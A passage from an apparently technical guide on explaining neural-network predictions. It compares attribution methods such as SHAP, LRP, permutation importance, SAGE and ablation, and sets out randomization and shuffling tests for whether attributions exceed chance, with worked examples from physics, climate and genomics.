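The climate benchmark is also easier than most real problems because it has no joint effects. It therefore can't test how a method divides joint effects, which LIME, SHAP and LRP do differently at A.

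### Deriving the answers from physics

The Lorenz-63 system does have joint effects, and its equations are known exactly:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state (x, y, z) circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Higgs and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead from the current state, and its forecasts had an R² of 0.9999.

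They then calculated from the equations alone how a small change in each starting value would change each forecast value. These nine slopes don't depend on the network. Multiplying the slopes by the starting values gives a physical counterpart to gradient times input. Averaging the slopes along the line from the mean state and multiplying by the distance gives a counterpart to integrated gradients.

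Across 500 states, the methods fell into three groups, each with its own physical counterpart:

| Group | Methods | Counterpart from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | Slopes |
| Attribution with an implicit baseline | Gradient times input, LRP | Slopes times starting values |
| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients, exact Shapley values | Average slopes times distance from the mean state |

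The gradient was almost uncorrelated with the methods that have an implicit baseline, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Except for the alpha-beta rule, the sizes of the attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with their matching counterpart, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the counterpart of the other attribution group. A scientist who compares SHAP values with physical slopes could easily reject a good explanation, because the two measure different things.

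The epsilon and gamma rules of LRP had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, but the alpha-beta rule had a correlation of only 0.68. Higgs and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule in just one layer and the epsilon rule in all the others, so the choice of rule in that one layer accounted for most of the difference in correlation.

Their most surprising result was that the explanations departed most from the physics inside the stable lobes, where the forecasts were best. In the corridor between the lobes, where forecast errors were larger, a small error in one direction grows quickly while errors in other directions don't. For six of the seven methods, the more lopsided this growth was, the better the explanations matched the physics (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80 between lopsidedness and mismatch).

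Higgs and colleagues explain this by what the network needed to learn. Wrong slopes cause bad forecasts in the corridor, so training corrects them there. In the lobes, errors hardly grow, so the network can forecast well with many different sets of wrong slopes.

The explanation is convincing, but the evidence linking lopsidedness to forecast error is weaker. Their rank correlation was only 0.23, so the study doesn't show that good forecasts generally come with bad explanations. The measure of mismatch may also contribute, because it compares directions, and when one direction dominates, an explanation that gets it right will score well even if it gets the others wrong. The study does establish that an R² of 0.9999 doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the right slopes everywhere.

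### When the network is wrong

When an attribution contradicts known physics, the error can be in the network rather than the attribution method, as the Lorenz study shows. Software calculates a network's gradient exactly, up to rounding, so if that gradient differs from the slopes of the Lorenz equations, the network has learned different slopes. Higgs and colleagues describe a similar case from 2026 involving GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting. Its gradients were numerically exact but overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold compared with a conventional weather model.

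An expert who rejects such an attribution as implausible discards evidence of a fault in the network. Before rejecting it, the expert can apply the method to a formula with a known answer, as Mamalakis and colleagues did, to find out whether the method can get this kind of problem right. The expert can also change the suspicious input by a realistic amount and run the network again. If the forecast changes as the attribution implies, the attribution is faithful and the network is at fault.

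The reverse mistake is to trust an attribution because it agrees with the physics the expert expects, when it may not describe what the network does. This mistake is harder to notice because people rarely check a result that looks right.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on the question, then on how much access the user has to the network, and then on the number of features:

| Question | Access needed | Method | Cost per prediction |
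|---|---|---|---|
| How does the output respond to a small change? | Gradients | Slopes | One backward pass |
| What does removing one feature do? | Predictions | Remove each feature in turn | One run per feature |
| How much did each of about 15 features or fewer contribute, compared with a baseline? | Predictions | Exact Shapley values | 2^M runs per baseline case |
| The same, for dozens or hundreds of features | Predictions | KernelSHAP with paired sampling, or a newer estimator | Often thousands of runs |
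| The same, for thousands of pixels or grid cells | Gradients | Integrated gradients or Deep SHAP | Up to a few hundred passes |
| Which words or image areas carried the signal through a large transformer? | All weights and activations | LRP, with rules fixed in advance | About one backward pass |
| In which direction does each feature push a small, nearly linear network? | Weights | Connection weights, on standardized inputs | Almost none |

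LIME and KernelSHAP need the same access to the network and a similar number of network runs. KernelSHAP is usually the better choice, because it is complete and has no kernel width to set. LIME is useful for people who want only a handful of features and will report the surrogate's fit and run LIME more than once. Garson's percentages are rarely, if ever, the best choice.

Higgs and colleagues recommend SHAP for tabular data and other problems with a moderate number of features, provided that users group or otherwise handle correlated features. For large maps they recommend gradients and LRP, which need only a backward pass. They consider gradients the easiest to verify, since many conventional weather models can calculate the same gradients from physics. That is a good reason to compute gradients as well, but not to present them as contributions.

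The amount of checking should depend on how often people will use the explanations. For a single prediction, it is enough to check the total of the attributions, remove the top few features one at a time, and rerun any method that uses random sampling. Someone choosing a method for routine use should also compare deleting the top-ranked features with deleting random patches of the same size and shape, randomize the network's weights while keeping their signs, and test the method on an artificial problem that resembles the real one. Retraining takes far more computation than any of these checks and is seldom worthwhile for judging explanations of one particular network.

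## From one prediction to predictive skill

An attribution explains a prediction whether or not the prediction is right. For input A, the example network outputs 7, and SHAP with a baseline of zeros attributes 5, 0 and 2 to the three features. These attributions would still be correct if the true outcome were −20, because SHAP does not use the outcome to calculate them.

As an extreme case, suppose someone trains a large network to predict coin tosses from lottery numbers, with heads counted as +10 and tails as −10. With enough hidden units, it can memorize this noise, fitting every toss in the training data. Its average output is 0, so whenever it predicts heads, a complete method must divide 10 among the lottery numbers. If its outputs for new draws are also +10 or −10, the attributions are just as large and complete, but half the predictions are wrong. The mean squared error is 200, twice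 the error from predicting 0 every time.

In *Feature Importance*, a chapter of an online textbook, Christoph Molnar ran a similar test on a support vector machine, another type of model. He trained it on 200 cases with 50 random features and an outcome unrelated to any of them, so no model could have predicted new cases better than a constant guess. Its mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on new data.

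### Checking for skill first

*Predictive skill* is how much better a network predicts unseen data than a simple reference forecast does. A common way to express it is

skill = 1 − (error of the network) / (error of the reference)

A perfect network has a skill of 1, and a network no better than the reference has a skill of 0. Skill equals R² when the errors are squared and the reference is the average outcome.

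Skill depends on the reference forecast. Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's temperature with a mean squared error of 4. If always forecasting the yearly average gives an error of 64, the network's skill is 0.94. But if persistence, which forecasts that tomorrow's temperature will be the same as today's, gives an error of 3, the skill is −0.33. Attributions might correctly show that this network relies on today's temperature, but its forecasts are less accurate than simply repeating that temperature.

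For a classifier, the reference may be random guessing, which with three equally common classes is right a third of the time. If one class makes up 90% of the cases, always choosing that class is a much harder reference to beat. The test cases must also be truly new. Days picked at random from a weather record are poor test cases because the days just before and after them are in the training data, so holding out whole years is better.

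*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists interpreting models that do not generalize well as a common mistake. According to the scikit-learn documentation page *Permutation feature importance*, a feature with little importance in a poor model could be highly predictive in a better one. Low predictive skill therefore undermines conclusions about unimportant features as well as important ones.

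### Averaging local attributions

The usual way to explain a model globally is to average its feature attributions over many cases. If a feature has attributions of +2 and −2 on two cases, its mean attribution is 0, even though the feature affected both predictions. Averaging the absolute values gives 2 but loses the fact that the effects had opposite directions.

If the SHAP baseline is the average prediction over the same cases, the signed means of all the features sum to zero because of completeness, and in a linear model each one is zero. The signed means are informative only for a subset of the cases, such as all the droughts.

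The mean absolute value also does not show how an effect is spread over the cases. A feature that contributes 100 to one case in a hundred and 0 to the rest gets the same score, 1, as a feature that contributes 1 to every case. Plotting the attributions for every case shows the difference.

Scientists often discard features with a low mean absolute SHAP value. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show that this can be a mistake even when the value is exactly zero. They constructed a function that clearly depends on the first of its two features, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring where the data lie. Interventional SHAP also evaluates the function at points off the ring, and the researchers chose its outputs there to cancel the feature's effect.

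Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before running SHAP. They prove that a small mean absolute SHAP value then implies that the function hardly depends on the feature, even if KernelSHAP estimates the SHAP values badly. The counterexample is artificial, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The remedy includes off-manifold inputs by design, so a feature may score highly only because of its effect on impossible cases.

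Some researchers average attribution maps over correct predictions only, hoping to see what made the network successful. But a network that guesses among three equally common classes is right about a third of the time, so the average can include predictions that were correct by chance. A useful check is to compare it with the average map for wrong predictions. If the same region stands out in both, reliance on that region doesn't explain why some predictions were right.

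None of these averages uses the true outcomes, except to select the cases. The memorizing network's lottery numbers would have a high mean absolute attribution on new data too.

### Two thermometers

A measure of a feature's contribution to predictive skill must compare predictions with outcomes. The main measures can disagree when features are correlated, as a small example shows.

Let x₁ and x₂ be readings from two thermometers side by side, so that they are almost identical, and let x₃ be an unrelated feature. All three follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is 2x₁ + x₃, and two linear networks predict it almost perfectly:

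Network P: f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

Network Q: f = 2x₁ + x₃

Always predicting the average outcome, 0, gives a mean squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. Both networks reduce this error to almost zero, so the improvement to explain is 5.

| Measure | Network P: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Network Q: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value, interventional | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6, 0, 0.8 |
| Permutation importance | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 0, 2 |
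| Permutation importance as a share | 33%, 33%, 33% | 80%, 0%, 20% |
| SAGE, conditional | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| SAGE, interventional | 2, 2, 1 | 4, 0, 1 |
| Ablation | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In network P, both thermometers earn as much attribution as x₃, yet removing either one and retraining costs no skill.

### Permutation importance and holdback randomization

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the error of the trained network rises:

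PIⱼ = E[L(y, f(x with feature j shuffled))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

Here y is the true outcome, L is the loss (a measure of error, such as squared error), and E is the average over the cases. The network is not retrained. In network P, shuffling x₁ replaces it with another case's value, x₁′. The error becomes x₁ − x₁′, which has a mean square of 1 + 1 = 2. In network Q the error is twice as large, so its mean square is 8.

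That 8 is more than the 5 units to be explained, because a shuffled reading harms prediction more than a missing one. Likewise, a forecaster without x₃ would lose 1 unit, but a network that receives false values of x₃ loses 2. Egmont-Petersen, Talmon and colleagues (1998) proved a related result for classifiers in *Assessing the importance of features for multi-layer perceptrons*. Their importance measures for a trained network give a lower bound on how often a classifier rebuilt without the feature can be correct.

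Permutation importance needs held-out data. Shuffling a memorized lottery number in the training data would greatly increase the error and make the number look important, even though it gives the model no predictive skill on new data.

The holdback input randomization method of Kemp and colleagues uses the same idea and reports each input's share of the network's predictive ability. The table shows similar shares, calculated from the increases in error after shuffling. Kemp and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known linear, non-linear and collinear relationships. It ranked the inputs correctly in every dataset and did at least as well as connection weights. But when inputs are near-copies of each other, there may be no single correct ranking. Networks P and Q predict equally well, but x₂ ranks differently in them because they use it differently.

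### SAGE: dividing the skill

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applies the Shapley value to the loss instead of the output. Its value function is the reduction in error from knowing the features in S:

v(S) = E[L(y, average prediction)] − E[L(y, f_S(x_S))]

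The function f_S gives the network's average output when only the features in S are known. With the conditional version, whichever thermometer comes first in an order reduces the error by 4 and the other doesn't reduce it further, so each gets 2 on average. The feature x₃ always reduces the error by 1.

The scores sum to 5, the whole improvement over the average prediction, so completeness also holds for skill. For the memorizing network on new data, the scores would sum to 100 − 200 = −100, which means its predictions are worse than the average prediction.

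Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional version, but their practical algorithm fills in missing features independently of the known ones, as KernelSHAP does. Network Q ignores x₂, but the conditional version still gives x₂ a score of 2, while the interventional version gives it 0. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects to giving credit to features that a model doesn't use. Covert and colleagues accept that this happens and suggest that it may sometimes be desirable. As with SHAP, the choice of version depends on whether the question is about the data or the network.

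SAGE scores are also a poor guide for selecting features. Sarpong and Commey warn that using Shapley scores this way is a separate decision that the axioms don't justify. In this example, the two thermometers have the highest scores, so someone limited to two features might choose them. Retraining the network on both thermometers would give an error of 1, while retraining it on one thermometer and x₃ would give an error of almost zero.

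### Ablation: doing without a feature

Ablation removes a feature, trains a new network without it and measures the loss of skill:

Ablationⱼ = E[L(y, f₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

Here f₋ⱼ is the retrained network and x₋ⱼ contains the remaining features. Unlike ROAR, ablation removes the same feature from every case, because it tests the feature rather than an attribution method.

Either thermometer can stand in for the other, so both have an ablation score of 0, but removing both lowers skill by 4 units. Dropping all zero-scoring features together could therefore remove most of the skill. Ablating correlated features as a group avoids this mistake.

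When many features overlap, removing them one at a time may reveal almost nothing. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) simulated data with three pairs of near-copies that determined the outcome and twelve irrelevant features. Ablation gave the six useful features scores about as small as the estimation errors for the irrelevant ones. Permutation importance and integrated gradients gave high scores to both members of each pair. Raskutti and colleagues explain that these two methods test whether the prediction function depends on a feature, and it depends on both copies. Ablation tests whether removing a feature raises the best achievable error, which doesn't depend on having both.

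Covert and colleagues compared the measures by retraining models on thousands of feature subsets. They then correlated each model's performance with the summed importance of its features.

| Measure | Bank marketing | Bike rentals | Credit quality | Breast cancer genes | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Permutation importance | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
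| Ablation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

Ablation failed on the digits because removing one pixel hardly affects a retrained network. The results for SAGE and permutation importance are equal to two decimal places on all five datasets, so this test gives little reason to prefer SAGE. However, SAGE produced a more plausible map of the digits, while permutation importance gave many of their central pixels negative scores.

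### When shuffling creates impossible cases

The thermometer networks are linear, so they remain well behaved when the two readings disagree, but a non-linear network may not. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy among the cases makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

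Hooker and Mentch measured how correlation affects permutation importance, using simulated data in which ten features had known linear effects. Five of the features, including x₁ and x₂, had an effect of size 1. When all the features were independent, neural networks with 20 hidden units ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above the other three features with the same effect, and often above a feature with an effect of 1.2. Linear models trained on the same data still gave the correct order. Hooker and Mentch conclude that the problem occurs when features are correlated and the model is flexible, because the model has to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data.

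Useless features can appear important even in a nearly linear model. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a linear model with interactions on data where x₁ and x₂ were almost identical and unrelated to the outcome. The fitted model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which is close to zero for every real case. Shuffling x₁ breaks its match with x₂, so this term alone adds about 2 × 0.36² ≈ 0.26 to the mean squared error, compared with the model's error of only 0.01 on real test cases.

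One remedy is conditional shuffling, which preserves a feature's relationship with the others. Each thermometer's score then falls to about zero, because the other thermometer nearly determines its reading. Conditional shuffling measures nearly the same thing as ablation. It doesn't require retraining, but it does require a model of how the features depend on one another. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three new restricted methods, and *TRIP* (2025) offers a test that detects scores made unreliable by extrapolation.

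### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Effect of near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the feature move this network's output? | Mean absolute attribution | Depends on how the network divides its weight between them |
| How much does this network's skill depend on receiving the feature's true values? | Permutation importance, holdback randomization | Same dependence, and extrapolation can inflate the scores |
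| What is the feature's share of the total skill? | SAGE | The conditional version divides the credit equally, even if the network uses only one |
| Could a new network do as well without the feature? | Ablation | Each looks unnecessary while the other remains |

Ablation is the most direct test of whether to keep paying for a measurement, although it requires retraining the network. Permutation importance is a good start for finding out what an existing network depends on, if the features are nearly independent or the user shuffles correlated ones together. SAGE is most useful when the user needs to divide all of the network's predictive skill among the features.

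Ablation scores also vary with the random starting weights, so interpreting a small difference requires training both the full and the reduced network several times.

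## Testing attributions against chance

An importance score that ignores signs can't be negative, so chance can only overstate the importance of a feature with no effect. Suppose a linear network is trained on 400 cases, with standardized inputs and noise in the outcome with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with no effect should have a weight of 0, but by chance its weight will typically be about 0.04 above or below that. Its mean absolute SHAP value is then about 0.032. A real feature with a weight of 0.5 gets 0.4, but twenty features with no effect get a total of about 0.64.

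A neural network with many weights can closely fit chance patterns. In *Multi-Layer Perceptron Neural Net Model Identifies Effect in Random Data*, Linden and Yarnold (2019) trained a network with default settings on 1,000 cases with ten randomly generated features. Its AUC was 0.724 on the training data but 0.507 in cross-validation, which scores each case with a network that did not train on it.

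The size of an attribution means little until we know how large it could be by chance. We can estimate this from a *null distribution*, which is the set of values the same statistic takes across many networks trained on shuffled data.

### The randomization test

Olden and Jackson proposed the best-known version in 2002. In the variation that Kingston and colleagues describe, it works like this:

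1. Train a network on the real data.
2. Record each input's connection weight and the separate products that make it up.
3. Shuffle the targets, so that each case gets the outcome of a randomly chosen case.
4. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record the same numbers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Compare each real connection weight with the shuffled ones for the same input.

Kingston and colleagues count an input as significant if its real weight is greater than 95% of its shuffled weights. Taken literally, this rule would miss every input with a negative effect, so comparing the weights' absolute values is better.

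The sums are also safer to compare across trained networks than the separate products. In the example network, x₂ has a product of −2 through h₁ and 1 through h₂. Renumbering the hidden units would swap these products but leave their sum of −1 and every prediction unchanged, so h₁ in one trained network doesn't necessarily correspond to h₁ in another.

Kingston and colleagues tried the test on their artificial series, in which only lags 1, 4 and 9 matter. They started with the previous 15 values as inputs and five hidden units. After each round they removed whatever was not significant, retrained the network and tested it again.

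After one round, the network had two hidden units but still had all 15 inputs. This network gave its largest connection weights to the irrelevant lags 12 and 13. After four rounds, only lags 1, 4 and 9 were left, with no hidden units, which is the right structure for a linear process. Backpropagation, the standard training method, took seven rounds to reach the same structure.

Both networks had a prediction error of about 0.54, so comparing their errors would not have revealed the problem. When Kingston and colleagues compared the right network's output with a noise-free version of the series, its error was only 0.100. Most of the 0.54 was therefore noise that no network could predict, and this noise hid any difference between the two networks.

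This is a good result for the test, but it comes from one linear series. The repeated pruning also weakens the 95% guarantee, because it uses the same data to select inputs and then to test the ones that remain.

### From connection weights to SHAP and LRP

The test for SHAP values uses each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in place of the connection weight in step 2, and the test for LRP uses the mean absolute relevance. The cases, baseline, number of sampled masks and LRP rules must be the same for the real and shuffled networks.

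The networks trained on shuffled outcomes must also go through the whole training procedure. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) shuffles the outcomes 200 times and repeats both the choice of model settings and the final training each time. If researchers use the real outcomes to choose the settings or features and shuffle them only for the final training, the network trained on real outcomes has an advantage over those trained on shuffled ones.

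Inspecting the attributions by eye cannot replace this comparison. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake some maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, including integrated gradients maps, for legitimate ones. On handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

The test's result can depend on whether the statistic is a raw value or a percentage. A well-regularized network trained on shuffled targets learns almost nothing, so its output hardly varies and its attributions are small. Converted to percentages, they still add up to 100%. A feature can therefore have the same percentage in networks trained on real and shuffled targets, even if its raw attribution is ten times larger with the real targets.

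The shuffled networks also give a null distribution for predictive skill, without further training. If the real network's skill is no better than theirs, there is little point in testing its features one by one.

Watts and Worner, in *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology*, used a different null: networks trained on variables chosen at random. They first trained networks to predict from 135 climate variables whether four insect pests were present in a region, and ranked the variables by connection weight. Networks they then trained on the top-ranked variables were more accurate than those trained on the same number of random ones in all 36 comparisons.

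However, they measured accuracy on the training data. Variables chosen because they fit some data will usually fit the same data better than random ones, even if the fit is due to chance. A fairer test would be to shuffle the targets, rank the variables again and measure how well the new top-ranked ones fit the shuffled targets.

### Calculating a p-value

Suppose that B shuffles give b values at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

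p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the real data as one of the possible arrangements. Without them, p could be 0, which would mean that chance could never produce the result. If x₂'s connection weight in the example network is −1, and 9 of 999 shuffled networks give it a weight of size 1 or more, p is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01.

The p-value is 0.01 both when none of 99 shuffles reaches the real value and when 9 of 999 do, but the estimate from 999 shuffles is more precise. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) calculates a confidence interval for the underlying probability that a shuffle reaches the real value. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 3.7% for 0 out of 99, and from about 0.4% to 1.7% for 9 out of 999.

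The number of shuffles also limits how small p can be. With 19 shuffles the smallest possible value is 0.05, and with 200 it is about 0.005. Each shuffle requires training another network, so on one computer 999 shuffles take about 17 hours if training takes a minute and nearly three years if it takes a day.

### Testing many features

At the 5% level, a test gives a false alarm for one meaningless feature in twenty. With 15 meaningless features and independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Anyone who tests all the features and reports the significant ones needs to correct for this.

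The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. For 15 features the limit becomes 0.0033, and a p-value that low requires at least 299 shuffles. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one less, and so on until one exceeds its limit.

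The choice between Bonferroni's and Holm's methods can matter in practice. In *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, Mandel and Barnett tested whether a network linked five genes to Parkinson's disease in data on 2,890 people. The p-values were below 0.001 for SNCA, 0.010 for PLXNA4, 0.086 for SPPL3, and 0.410 and 0.756 for two genes included for comparison. Bonferroni's limit is 0.01, so PLXNA4 is exactly at the limit. Holm's method raises the limit for PLXNA4 to 0.0125, so PLXNA4 passes, but SPPL3 fails.

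For a heatmap with thousands of pixels, both corrections are so strict that few real effects may remain significant. Grouping the pixels into regions reduces the number of tests. Alternatively, the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported features, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

Shuffling can also correct for testing many features at once, while accounting for correlations between them. The real scores are compared with the largest score of any feature in each shuffled network. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) did this for features inside a language model rather than for its inputs. The largest real score was 31.55. The largest score in each shuffle averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles, and none reached 31.55.

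This works best if all the features would get similar scores by chance. If one meaningless feature always gets a large score, it determines every maximum, and no other feature can pass the test. Dividing each feature's score by its own average under shuffling helps.

### Shuffling the targets or one feature

Target shuffling breaks every feature's link with the outcome at once. Feature shuffling breaks the link for only one feature, by randomly reassigning its values among the cases before retraining the network. It measures how much attribution a feature receives when it was meaningless during training, unlike permutation importance, which shuffles a feature after training.

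The two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the outcome is 3x₁ + 0.4x₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a linear network trains on 100 cases with independent, standardized features. Its weight for x₂ will be about 0.4.

| Shuffled column | Unexplained variation after shuffling | Typical chance weight of x₂ | Size needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 3x₁ + 0.4x₂ + noise | 0.32 | 0.63 |
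| x₂ | 0.4x₂ + noise | 0.11 | 0.21 |

x₂ is clearly significant with feature shuffling but not with target shuffling, because shuffling the target also turns the large effect of x₁ into noise. Target shuffling is suited to testing whether the network has learned anything, and feature shuffling to testing whether a particular feature's score could be due to chance.

Mandel and Barnett test a feature by calculating the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to that feature. They then shuffle the feature, retrain the network and recalculate the average, repeating this process 500 times. In simulations with independent features, the test gave false alarms between 2.4% and 5.6% of the time, close to or below the intended 5%. It also detected abrupt joint effects that linear regression and smooth additive models mostly missed.

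### Credit for meaningless genes

In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) shows how large an attribution a meaningless feature can receive. Neoantigens are short protein fragments, or peptides, that occur only in tumours. Designers of personalized cancer vaccines want to know which ones will provoke an immune response. González used a database of 199 peptides, 129 of which provoke a response, and described each one with seven features. These included the gene the peptide came from and its HLA allele, the variant of the molecule that displays the peptide to immune cells.

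The peptides came from 173 genes, 153 of which contributed only one peptide each. In a neural network with 16 hidden units, the gene received 71.8% of the total mean absolute SHAP value and the HLA allele 13.0%. In each of six tree-based models, the gene received at most 3.7%.

González then removed features and retrained. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5.

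| Features available | Neural network | Average of 12 types of model |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| All except gene | 0.724 | 0.714 |
| HLA allele only | 0.693 | 0.686 |
| All except gene and HLA allele | 0.521 | 0.629 |

The neural network did no worse without the gene, but without the HLA allele as well it was close to guessing.

To explain the gene's high SHAP share, González shuffled the genes among the peptides, retrained the models and ran SHAP again. With the real genes, the neural network's share was 1.01 times its average over five shuffles, so randomly assigned genes also received a share of about 71%. The ratios for three linear models were between 0.98 and 1.04. González calls this a "shuffled-label control", but it shuffles the gene names and leaves the outcomes unchanged.

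González concludes that SHAP can fail on features with many categories, but it would be more accurate to say that SHAP correctly described a network that had memorized the data. The network had trained on all 199 peptides. Most of them came from a gene that no other peptide shared, so the network could learn their outcomes from the gene alone. Changing the gene did change its predictions. But a new peptide usually comes from a gene the network has never seen, so this memorization doesn't help it predict new outcomes. Calculating the attributions on held-out peptides would be another useful check.

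The control used only five shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6 and the ratios are not a significance test. González also shuffled the gene, HLA allele and tumour type together, so the gene's null share comes from networks that had lost the information in the other two as well.

The control also missed a useful feature, the HLA allele. In the tree-based models, the allele's share was 2.31 to 4.30 times its shuffled share. In the five types of model that give each gene its own weight, including the neural network, the average ratio was only 1.03, yet the ablation shows that the neural network depended on the HLA allele. The ratio may have been low partly because shares are percentages. The gene's share was about 71% whether or not it was shuffled, which left little room for the HLA allele's share to rise. So a feature may be useful even if its share is no higher than when it is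 shuffled.

### When features are correlated

Mandel and Barnett found that feature shuffling gives too many false alarms when features are correlated. For a feature with no effect of its own, the false alarm rate was 5% when the features were independent, 9% when their average correlation was 0.13 and 32% when it was 0.60.

For example, if two features in a linear model have a correlation of 0.9, the chance variation in each weight is about 2.3 times as large as for independent features, because the model can hardly separate their effects. Shuffling one feature removes this correlation, so its weight varies less. The null distribution is then too narrow, and a feature with no effect passes the 5% test about 39% of the time.

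Target shuffling avoids this because it leaves the features unchanged, but it also turns the effects of the other features into noise. A compromise is to shuffle only the part of the outcome that a simpler model can't explain. Mandel and Barnett do this to test whether an effect is non-linear. They fit a smooth additive model in which the tested feature has a linear effect, shuffle the model's errors among the cases and add them back to its predictions. Training a network on these new outcomes shows how much curvature appears by chance. To test for any effect at all, one could leave the feature out of the simpler model.

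Another approach uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features. Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as its original, but no connection with the outcome beyond what those features carry. Researchers make one for every feature, train a network on the originals and knockoffs together, and subtract each knockoff's importance from that of its original. For a feature that adds nothing to the others, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. If 20 differences are above a threshold t and one is below −t, the estimated proportion of false discoveries is (1 + 1)/20 = 10%.

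The method needs only one training run, although a different set of knockoffs can give a different selection. It suits large numbers of features, because keeping the estimate at 10% requires selecting at least ten features. The method also needs a good model of how the features depend on one another. For the two almost identical thermometers, each knockoff would have to be almost identical to its original, so neither thermometer could stand out from its knockoff.

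Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information beyond the other features, which a significant SHAP value doesn't show. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which x₁ influences x₂, x₂ influences x₃, and only x₃ influences the outcome directly. Once x₃ is known, x₁ and x₂ add no information about the outcome. But Shapley values for predictive skill average each feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features, including those in which x₁ comes first, so the three features get 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. With enough data, all three would be significant. *MinShap* proposes taking the smallest contribution instead of the average, which gives 0, 0 and 1.

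### Time series and grouped data

Shuffling treats the cases as interchangeable, but successive days of weather are not. Suppose two unrelated daily series each have a correlation of 0.9 between one day and the next. Over 500 days, they contain about as much independent information as 50 unrelated days, so they can easily drift together by chance. Shuffling the days removes this drift from the null distribution. A correlation of 0.09 then looks significant, although unrelated series like these would produce a larger one, positive or negative, more than half the time.

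The remedy is to keep neighbouring values together, either by shuffling long blocks, such as whole years, or by using a circular shift, which moves the entire series forward and puts the values that fall off the end at the beginning. Both methods allow fewer arrangements than shuffling single values. A 40-year record has only 39 shifts by whole years, which makes 40 arrangements with the original order, so p can't be lower than 1/40, or 0.025.

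The shifts also have to be long enough. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) measured this on quarterly records of companies' actions, where its test had an AUC of 0.658.

| Shift | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.658 |
| 1 quarter | 0.627–0.675 |
| 2 quarters | 0.629 |
| 4 quarters | 0.517 |
| 5–8 quarters | 0.480–0.507 |

Shifting the series by one quarter barely changed the relationship, so a null distribution that includes such shifts contains much of the effect it is supposed to exclude. The study's main test uses only shifts of at least five quarters.

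Kingston and colleagues shuffled their series freely. This probably did little harm, because the random part of each value was independent of the one before and the network received the lags that explained the rest. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a network that lacks an important lag.

Grouped data cause a similar problem. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) point out in *Beyond Perfect Scores* that many biomedical datasets contain thousands of images or measurements from a few dozen patients or bacterial strains. Because a network can learn to recognise each strain and remember its label, they shuffle labels between whole strains.

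Handwritten digits provide an example. A network separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with 98.5% accuracy. But there are 252 ways to assign the ten digits to two labelled groups of five, and the network learned most of the other divisions at least as well, giving a p-value of 0.91. The high accuracy was therefore no evidence that the digits 0–4 had anything in common.

In another test, a network used the light scattered by bacteria to identify strains resistant to the antibiotic methicillin. It had an accuracy of 80.2% and a p-value of 0.8. Wadduwage and colleagues interpret this and similar results from two other networks as agreement that the data contain no sign of resistance. That may be true, but the test used only five strains, two of them resistant, so there were only ten ways to assign the labels. Even with a perfect signal, the p-value could not have been below 0.1, however many measurements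 they took of each strain.

### Different starting weights

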